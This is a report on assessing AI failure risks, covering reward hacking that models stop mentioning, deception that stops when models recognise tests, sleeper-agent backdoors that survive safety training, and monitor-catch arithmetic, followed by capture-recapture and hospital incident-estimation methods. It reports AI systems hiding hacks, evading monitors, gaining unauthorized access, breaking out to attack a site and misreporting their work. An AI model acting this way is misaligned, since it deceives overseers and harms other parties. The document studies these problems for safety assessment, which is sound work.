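A falling count can also mean that a model has stopped mentioning its hacks. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's account of its work on that model, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect of such a penalty using a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how much Gemini 4 Argon was affected, if at all.

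In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in what the model wrote. But features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

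Suppose the model produced 1,000 hacks in some period at the start, and the number of hacks grew in line with those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

A team that counted only the mentioned hacks would report a fall of 10 per cent, although the total had risen by a quarter and the silent hacks had quadrupled. A team that searched for hacking terms would report a fall of 61 per cent. The growth to 1,260 is a guess, since Google measured features of the solutions and not the number of hacks. But even if the total had stayed at 1,000, the mentioned hacks would have fallen to 636, which would look like progress although there were as many hacks as before.

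In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, but two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training will tend to produce this result whenever it penalises only the violations that a monitor detects. A small example shows why. An honest approach to a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and a hack succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Success earns 1 point, and the model loses 2 points if the monitor catches a hack. The average rewards are:

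- honest work: 0.3
- an obvious hack that the monitor catches 60 per cent of the time: 0.9 − (0.6 × 2) = −0.3
- a subtle hack that it catches 10 per cent of the time: 0.9 − (0.1 × 2) = 0.7

Training would replace the obvious hack with the subtle one. Raising the penalty to 7 points would reduce the subtle hack's earnings to 0.2 and make honest work the better choice, but only until the model found a hack that the monitor caught 5 per cent of the time, which would earn 0.55. METR suggests using the monitor to find and repair the flaw in the scoring instead of punishing the model. The hack then earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

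METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less open misbehaviour. Taken too far, this reasoning would make every result bad news. A reasonable test is whether the improvement also shows up on a check that played no part in training. A low rate of misbehaviour on an outside test such as Gray Swan's is therefore better evidence than a low rate on the developer's own monitor.

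### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

There is reason to worry even about reward hacks that do no harm themselves. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with a similar finding.

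According to Rogero's summary of the 2025 study, further training on human feedback stopped the bad behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. This remedy partly hid the problem, because a developer who tested the model by chatting with it would have thought the training had worked.

A remedy called inoculation prompting did better. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to defy them. The developer removes this permission before releasing the model. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several.

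Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested two remedies for models trained on deliberately bad examples, such as insecure code, and found that neither fully worked. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. A version of GPT-4o trained on data that was 20 per cent insecure code gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22 per cent when instructed to format its answers as code.

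Inoculation prompting also left triggers, including some instructions that meant the opposite of the original permission. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the permission produces. This might help developers decide which prompts to test.

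The remedies are still worth using. Dubiński and colleagues found that they also reduced misbehaviour when the triggers were present, and that inoculation left less misbehaviour when the model trained on its own answers or on examples with reasoning, as it would in the training that produces real hacks. Their experiments were small and artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial models. A developer who has used one of these remedies should test the model in settings that resemble those where it learned to cheat.

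### Whether hacks are cheap to fix

Reward hacking can be easy to reverse. A programmer could rewrite the dose function in ten minutes and add a test at 30 kg, and if the hospital hadn't started using it, no harm would remain. Most of the hacks METR describes could also be fixed without lasting harm.

Fixing one hack doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for others. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Rogero reports that after the crash in July, OpenAI removed its models' administrator access, repaired the flaws they had exploited and carried on training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks,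 apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

A developer can return to a copy of the model from before the hacking began and lose only the training since then. But the developer has to know when the hacking began, and if it went unnoticed for two months, the loss could be large enough to make a quick patch more attractive. Going back also doesn't undo the harm to the company that the models attacked, or to a child who has already received the wrong dose.

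The argument that reward hacks are easy to fix is sound for a single hack found early, but much weaker for a habit of hacking the model learned in training.

### Ratings for reward hacking

| | A single hack | A habit learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low per hack, but high if people rely on the result for something like a drug dose | Potentially very high in total, because it can spread to sabotage and attacks |
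| Likelihood | From under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent of runs, depending on the model and task | Unknown for most released models |
| Noticing, from the score alone | Very hard | Very hard |
| Noticing, with independent checks | Easy to moderate | Moderate to hard |
| Reversing | Easy if found early | Hard, because some remedies only hide it |

Estimates of how likely a single hack is come from tests, which may exaggerate the likelihood. Many tests give models hard tasks with scoring systems the models can tamper with, and ordinary users rarely do this. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that looked at real coding sessions instead. The study found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, and rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

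The severity rating for a learned habit is the least certain. It rests mainly on laboratory studies and one major incident at a company, and nobody knows how often a model that cheats on its tests goes on to do something worse.

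## Deception, a failure that the system conceals

Anyone who reads the special-cased dose function can see the trick. But suppose the coding model also told the hospital that it had checked the function at twenty other weights, when it had checked none. The hospital would have a false belief about the model's work and less reason to read the code. The model's report could be deception or a mistake, and we couldn't tell which from its wording alone.

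### What counts as evidence of a goal

A false statement counts as deception only if it serves some goal, and the goal is harder to establish than the falsehood. The false report about the dose function has at least four possible explanations, and each needs different evidence.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model confused a plan to run the checks with a record of running them | None needed |
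| Sycophancy | The user wrote "I assume you tested this properly", and the model agreed | None needed, only that the answer follows the user's view |
| Reward hacking | Training gave higher scores to reports that mentioned thorough checks | The false report raises the score, which the developer can look up |
| Deception | The false report kept the hospital from inspecting the code | The false belief helps to achieve something, and the model misreports less when it wouldn't help |

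The explanations can overlap. A model may hack its tests and then deceive people about it, and a developer would need to fix both.

An experimenter can test whether a model's false reports serve a goal by changing what they would achieve if believed. Suppose the model misreports its checks 4 per cent of the time when nothing depends on the answer, and 30 per cent of the time when an honest answer would lead a reviewer to cancel its task. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain the gap. If the rate were 4 per cent in both cases, error would be the better explanation. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require the model to be conscious or to want anything as a person does.

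Scheming is a stronger claim than deception. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, use the term for "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Evidence of scheming has to show that the model pursues a goal its developers don't want, without being told to. They also separate capability from propensity. A model that lies when told to has shown that it can lie, but not how often it would lie without the instruction.

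### Why a detection rating fits badly

An engineer can set a detection rating for worn bearings by trying a check on 100 of them. If the check misses ten, it will probably miss about one in ten in the factory too, because a bearing is equally worn whether or not anyone is measuring it. A deceptive system may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the miss rate measured in the laboratory may be far lower than the rate in ordinary use.

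Repeating the check doesn't help much either. If a model recognises each of six tests and behaves well in all of them, the six results provide little more evidence than one.

Models often recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements from Anthropic, whose researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but they suggest that counting only what a model writes will miss a good deal of recognition.

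Some of this may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a well-informed model given one could reasonably suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

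Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. That is a poor excuse if the model is wrong and its actions affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

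### Two readings of a low count

When a test finds little deception, either the model rarely deceives people or it does so mostly outside tests. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, shows how much the result should change anyone's mind.

Suppose a regulator believes that, of every 1,000 models, 900 are honest, 50 deceive people both in and outside tests, and 50 deceive people only outside tests. The regulator runs a test and counts apparent cases of deception. Honest models get a low count 95 per cent of the time; the rest of the time, they make errors that look like deception. Models that deceive both in and outside tests get a low count 10 per cent of the time, and models that deceive only outside tests get a low count 90 per cent of the time.

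| Type of model | Number before the test | Number with a low count | Share of all low counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 855 | 94.5% |
| Openly deceptive | 50 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Deceptive only outside tests | 50 | 45 | 5.0% |

For the last type, Bayes' rule gives:

P(type | low count) = P(low count | type) × P(type) / P(low count) = 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.905 ≈ 0.05

The test leaves the probability that the model is of the more worrying type unchanged at 5 per cent. The regulator has still learned something useful, because open deception is now nine times less likely. If models of the more worrying type got a low count 99 per cent of the time, a low count would slightly raise the probability of that type, to 5.4 per cent.

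A better-disguised test would lower the share of deceptive models among those with low counts. If only 20 per cent of the models that deceive outside tests got a low count, they would make up ten of the 870 models with low counts, or 1.1 per cent. Readers need to know how often a concealing model would fail the test, but few published test results include this figure. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint that a safety benchmark's 97 per cent pass rate doesn't show how small a misalignment the benchmark could detect.

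Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly, by subtracting a behaviour's rate in ordinary use from its rate in tests. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer promises a rate of no more than 10 per cent in use. If other evidence puts the gap at minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent and the promise is false, although the test appeared to support it. They also prove that no average over both settings can reveal the gap. For example, a model that always shows some behaviour in tests and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both.

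A third possible explanation for a low count is that developers' training simply taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks, which models could do without recognizing that they are being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened.

### Training a model not to act covertly

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, encountered this problem in a study they published in September 2025. They measured how often models acted covertly, trained them not to, and measured again. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation, including the possibility that they were being tested.

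The researchers then manipulated that awareness, which gives much better evidence of its effect than a correlation would. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a model could act covertly in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does.

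| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Covert behaviour in the other tests | 10% | 10% |
| Covert behaviour over all tests | 8% | 2% |

The measured rate falls by three-quarters, although the model is as likely as before to act covertly when it doesn't recognise a test. The direction of the published results doesn't imply that the real training was this ineffective. A developer could check by comparing the rates before and after training on tests the model showed no sign of recognising, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in what it writes.

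*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't show that the result is false. The effect of recognition has to be measured for each model and behaviour.

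### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

Deception would be fairly easy to reverse if developers could train it away once they found it. In an early and influential study of this question, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) introduced "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave harmfully when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. They then applied the usual safety methods to see whether the harmful behaviour would go away.

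The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which models' harmful behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, where developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise the triggers for their harmful behaviour more precisely. They then looked safe in evaluations but still had the behaviour.

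For a risk ranking, this means deception is harder to reverse. If a developer discovers deception and trains against it until it no longer appears, the training may have removed it or may have only narrowed the conditions in which it appears, and the developer can't tell which from the same tests. The developer could return to an older copy of the model, as with reward hacking, but would need to know which copy came before the problem.

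Because the researchers put the behaviour into the model themselves, the study is evidence of how hard such behaviour is to remove, but not of how often it arises. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on conditional misalignment partly address this limit, since nobody designed the triggers that remained after their remedies, but those models were also trained on deliberately bad examples.

There has also been some progress on detection. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, the model then behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging because the researchers already knew how the model behaved outside tests, and their method recovered that behaviour. But the method requires access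 to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have, and a model whose concealment arose by accident may not respond the same way.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

These difficulties became practical in August 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether misalignment in its models could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from its previous rating of "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

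Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic repeatedly treats not having observed some kind of misalignment as evidence that it is unlikely. That inference works only if the models couldn't have hidden it. In terms of the regulator's test, Anthropic is arguing that a model that was hiding misalignment would probably have got a high count.

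Another part of the argument concerns repeated attempts. A misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, many attempts would happen where Anthropic's monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. Suppose half of all attempts are within view and the monitors catch 30 per cent of those, so each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of detection. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is:

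1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

If a model makes only one attempt, the chance of catching it is 15 per cent. The argument therefore works well for frequent, careless misbehaviour but poorly for a model that acts rarely and chooses when. Catching one attempt in twenty is also too late if an earlier attempt did irreversible harm. Anthropic treats irreversible threats under a separate claim, and says only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

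METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They also questioned the report's methods and were not confident the methods would detect a higher risk.

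The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions. Their agreement counts for something, but the reason for it is temporary. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm in secret, each more capable model needs a new argument. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that the relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale and that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

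The cybersecurity incidents give some idea of how well monitoring works when nothing suggests that a model is trying to evade it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff came across them only in August, while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed in the company's records for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

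### Whether experimenters induce the deception they find

Sceptics doubt that deception in laboratory tests reveals much about ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that the apes had signed remarkable sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then studied recordings of a chimp called Nim and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

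Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI experiments. In one well-known scenario, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. The published materials acknowledge that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the model's goal and put it under strong pressure. In another study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed it to, which is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. Contradictory instructions can also make results hard to interpret. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down must disobey one of the two instructions, and Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether it wavers as much when choosing between two desserts.

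These are good objections to using such experiments to estimate likelihood, but weaker objections to using them as warnings, since a scenario that puts a model under pressure can still resemble a real office. Summerfield and colleagues also accept some of the evidence, including that o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the board in 74 per cent of games, though they object that the same study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. Since they wrote in July 2025, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) has charted real incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still argue that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

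Sceptics can also object that nobody could disprove the claim, which is a risk with any hidden failure. If deception gets the highest detection rating by definition, a clean test counts only as evidence that the deception is well hidden. *Is alignment even falsifiable*, a LessWrong post, points out that one clear case is enough to show that a model is misaligned, but 1,000 passes out of 1,000 don't show that it is aligned. Those passes do make a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely, but only for situations that the model treats the same way as the tests.

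A model that hides its behaviour in tests must behave differently when it takes a situation to be real, so experimenters can test for concealment by looking for that difference over many runs. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2 of 500 tasks with obvious signs of a test and in 20 of 500 matched tasks without them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If several such experiments found no gap, a believer in hidden deception could still say that the model had recognised every task as a test. They should then have to show some sign of that recognition, inside the model or in its writing, or lower their estimate of how likely the deception is. Researchers can also check the method on models with a deliberately planted hidden fault, as blind auditing experiments do.

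Deception shouldn't automatically get the maximum rating, because some of it is easy to find. Even a 10 on the radiotherapy scale of Huq and colleagues means only that a check misses more than a fifth of cases, and people can test whether it does.

### Scores for open and concealed deception

A single set of scores would combine the false reports that developers already catch with a kind of deception that may not yet exist outside laboratories.

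| | Open deception | Deception that stops when the model recognises a test |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low to moderate per occurrence | Potentially catastrophic in total |
| Likelihood | Real cases exist, but no reliable rate for ordinary use | Unknown, and probably low for the models Anthropic assessed in mid-2026 |
| Noticing, with tests the model can recognise | Easy to moderate | Very hard |
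| Noticing, with disguised tests, monitoring and internal measurements | Easy | Hard |
| Reversing | Easy if people haven't yet acted on the false report | Hard, because training may only hide it |

The total severity of concealed deception is high because the behaviour could continue through many decisions, including the decision to release the model. Anthropic's report also considers models that tamper with safety research or the training of later models. Removing the deceptive model would not repair that damage, so the developer would have to find out which results and later models it had affected.

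The likelihood estimate for concealed deception relies largely on METR's judgement that the models weren't capable enough and on the absence of confirmed cases. By Bayes' rule, that absence is weak evidence, because confirmed cases would be rare even if concealed deception were common. Reports under SB 53's clause on deception may eventually add real cases, though only those that developers detect.

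Noticing scores need a date as well as a list of checks. A rating for concealed deception may go out of date with the next training run, even if the checks stay the same, because the new model may be better at recognising those checks. A detection rating for a worn bearing, by contrast, stays valid until someone changes the bearing or the gauge.

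## Estimating failures that nobody has noticed

Nobody can count failures that nobody has noticed, but teams can estimate how many there are. Biologists estimate the number of deer in a forest from the animals they catch, and software testers use similar arithmetic for faults. Without such an estimate, a high score for a hidden failure is open to the objection that it is only a guess, since two teams with the same evidence might guess 3 and 9.

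### Planting known faults

Suppose reviewers are about to check a hospital's prescribing software. A tester secretly inserts 20 faults and keeps a list of them. The reviewers find 8 of the 20, along with 30 real faults that were already there. They caught 40 per cent of the planted faults, and if they are equally good at catching real ones:

estimated real faults = 30 / 0.40 = 75

About 45 real faults remain, and the tester also has to remove the 12 planted faults that nobody found. The estimated chance that a fault gets past this review, U, is 60 per cent, which the team can convert to a rating on its detection scale.

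Twenty planted faults is a small sample. Reviewers who find 8 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent, so there could be between 47 and 157 real faults. If the tester had planted 200 and the reviewers had found 80, the range would narrow to between 64 and 90 real faults. Even the wider range implies that at least 17 real faults are probably still in the software.

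A larger sample doesn't help if the planted faults are unlike the real ones. Testers plant the faults they can think of, and reviewers are likely to think of the same ones. If the reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the real faults, the 30 they found imply a total of 150, twice the estimate. Planting faults that are harder to find than the real ones makes the estimate too high. Testers can avoid overestimating the reviewers' catch rate by planting copies of real faults that got past earlier reviews.

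### Two reviewers who work separately

The capture-recapture method needs no planted faults. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then count the marked animals in a later catch. If most of that catch is marked, the population is small. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how this works when two people inspect the same software. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists.

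| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer found it** | 6 | 14 |
| **First reviewer missed it** | 9 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 20 faults, or 30 per cent. If that reviewer also found 30 per cent of all the faults, then 15 is 30 per cent of the total:

estimated faults = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the reviewers found 29 different faults, so they missed about 21.

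The formula assumes that the set of faults doesn't change between the two reviews, that the reviewers work independently, and that every fault is equally easy to find. The first assumption holds if both reviewers read the same version. But some faults are usually harder to find than others, and this matters most for insidious failures.

Suppose the software has 100 faults, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. Each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of finding each easy fault and a 5 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 easy faults and 3 hard ones. They have about 10 easy faults in common and almost no hard ones, so the formula gives an estimate of about 52. Together, the reviewers have found about 36 different faults and believe that about 16 remain, when the actual number is about 64.

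The error always goes in this direction when the same faults are hard for both reviewers. If p is the chance that a reviewer finds a particular fault, and is the same for both reviewers, then roughly:

estimate = true number × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

If p is the chance that a reviewer finds a given failure, the average of p² is larger than the square of the average p unless every p is the same. The overlap between two reviewers is then larger than it would be if all failures were equally easy to find, so the estimate of the total comes out too low. Reviewers who compare notes also lower the estimate, because talking increases the overlap. Specialists can raise it too far, since a pharmacist and a security engineer, for example, may find quite different faults in the same software and so have little overlap. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

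Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several capture-recapture models on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

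El-Emam and Laitenberger were more hopeful about two inspectors, but they asked an easier question, whether the estimate helps a team decide to inspect again. A team with 64 faults left can make that decision without an accurate estimate. In their simulations, the best version was Chapman's, which adjusts for small samples and gives 47 faults in the example instead of 50. It led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which is a low standard but apparently a common practice. In a Hewlett-Packard survey they cite, over half of those questioned had never reinspected anything, although inspections find only 57 per cent of defects on average.

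### Harm that hospitals did not report

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of how much an incident log can miss, because researchers can search patients' records for harm that nobody reported. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of finding harm on 795 records from three large American hospitals. In one method, trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, searched each record for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote. When they found a trigger, they looked more closely, and a physician confirmed any harm.

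| Method | Harmful events found |
|---|---|
| Record review with triggers | 354 |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 |
| Hospitals' own voluntary reports | 4 |

Record review found about ten times as many events as the automated search, which is the comparison in the title, and nearly ninety times as many as the voluntary reports. Classen and colleagues chose hospitals with well-established safety programmes, so these weren't careless hospitals.

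Part of the gap comes from what the methods count. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, preventable or not, and staff may not think of an unavoidable side effect as an incident. But 354 is probably too low, because a review can find only what somebody wrote down. Capture-recapture might have given an estimate of the rest, but the three counts add up to exactly the study's total of 393 events, so there is no overlap to base an estimate on.

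A national sample gave a less extreme figure. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reporting systems captured about 14 per cent of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff didn't consider another 61 per cent reportable. The remaining 25 per cent were the kinds of events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

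Staff may have noticed most of the harm that went unreported. A nurse who treats a patient's bad reaction to a drug has noticed it, even without filing a report. For the nurse, U is close to zero, but the hospital's safety committee learns nothing. Better monitoring equipment would do little about this, but a clearer list of what to report, which the inspector general recommended, might help a lot.

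In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* put the uncaptured share at about half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals had failed to capture 49 per cent, and the inspector general couldn't tell for another 16 per cent. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 14 per cent captured, because the newer study also counted events that reached hospitals' other surveillance systems.

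The corrected total for a log depends heavily on the capture rate used. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, in which voluntary reporting found about 4 per cent of the events that trigger-based review found. Ten reports would imply about 70 events at a capture rate of 14 per cent, 250 at 4 per cent, and 1,000 at the 1 per cent in Classen and colleagues' hospitals. A hospital would do better to review a random sample of its own records than to use any of these rates.

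### ECRI's call for reports of AI errors

There is not yet even a rough capture rate for AI errors in healthcare. When ECRI asked hospitals and clinicians in August 2026 to report such errors, it noted that no central system for healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had encountered AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

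The most useful figure may be the 35 per cent of respondents who couldn't say whether they had seen an error, even though their job is to know about errors. The survey can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI outputs the respondents saw or how many wrong ones they accepted. More reports will show which kinds of error occur, but not how often.

A hospital could plant errors to help estimate how many go unnoticed. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, were the AI tools that ECRI's respondents had encountered most often. In a test, actors could play the patients, and a tester could change 20 details in the scribe's notes, such as an allergy or a dose. The share that clinicians correct before signing is their detection rate. Health Data Management reported in November 2026 that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating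 AI devices after deployment, and this kind of test would fit well in it.

### A risk assessment that left out the commonest failure

FMEA teams usually estimate occurrence and detection from experience, and people seldom check their estimates. Shebl and colleagues checked those of two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009, each team carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and the researchers compared the results with three years of incident reports.

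Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. No other scale or rule for combining scores would have helped, because a failure that isn't on the list gets no score. The researchers also asked 56 other health professionals to check the lists. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, named other failures missing from the lists, including failures in checking for allergies.

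The teams' scores didn't match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while the people who filed the reports mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days was labeled "rare" in the database. The teams also gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none.

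Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst effects, which is plausible for severity. The disagreement about frequency is harder to interpret because the reports aren't a reliable standard. If the trust captured only 14 per cent of incidents, its 22 reports would imply about 157 incidents over three years, or roughly one a week, and the teams' higher estimates might be closer to the truth. The omitted doses are stronger evidence against the teams because they appeared even in an incomplete log.

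Two teams can estimate how many failure modes they have both missed by making separate lists and comparing them, as two software reviewers can do with bugs. If the lists have little overlap, there are probably many failure modes that neither team has thought of. The estimate is likely to be too low, though, since teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

### Planted objectives and incidents that monitors missed

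Researchers can also test auditors by planting a fault in an AI model, since the researchers already know what the auditors should find. In Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing experiment, teams looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

If several teams look for one objective planted in a model, the share that succeed is a detection rate across teams for that objective. This is a different measurement from planting 20 faults in a program, and a developer can't use it to estimate what share of other hidden objectives those teams would find. That would take many models with different objectives. The rate also depends on each team's access, so a company shouldn't assume that testers who can only chat with the model will succeed as often as auditors who could search its training data and examine its internals. An objective that researchers trained in on purpose may also be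 easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary failures in Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent.

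Chen and colleagues give several reasons. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from ones built for other software. A monitor that counts failed requests won't detect a request that succeeds but returns nonsense, which can happen when a graphics chip is faulty. Users often had to report such cases. The monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent for other services, and making them more sensitive would have produced even more.

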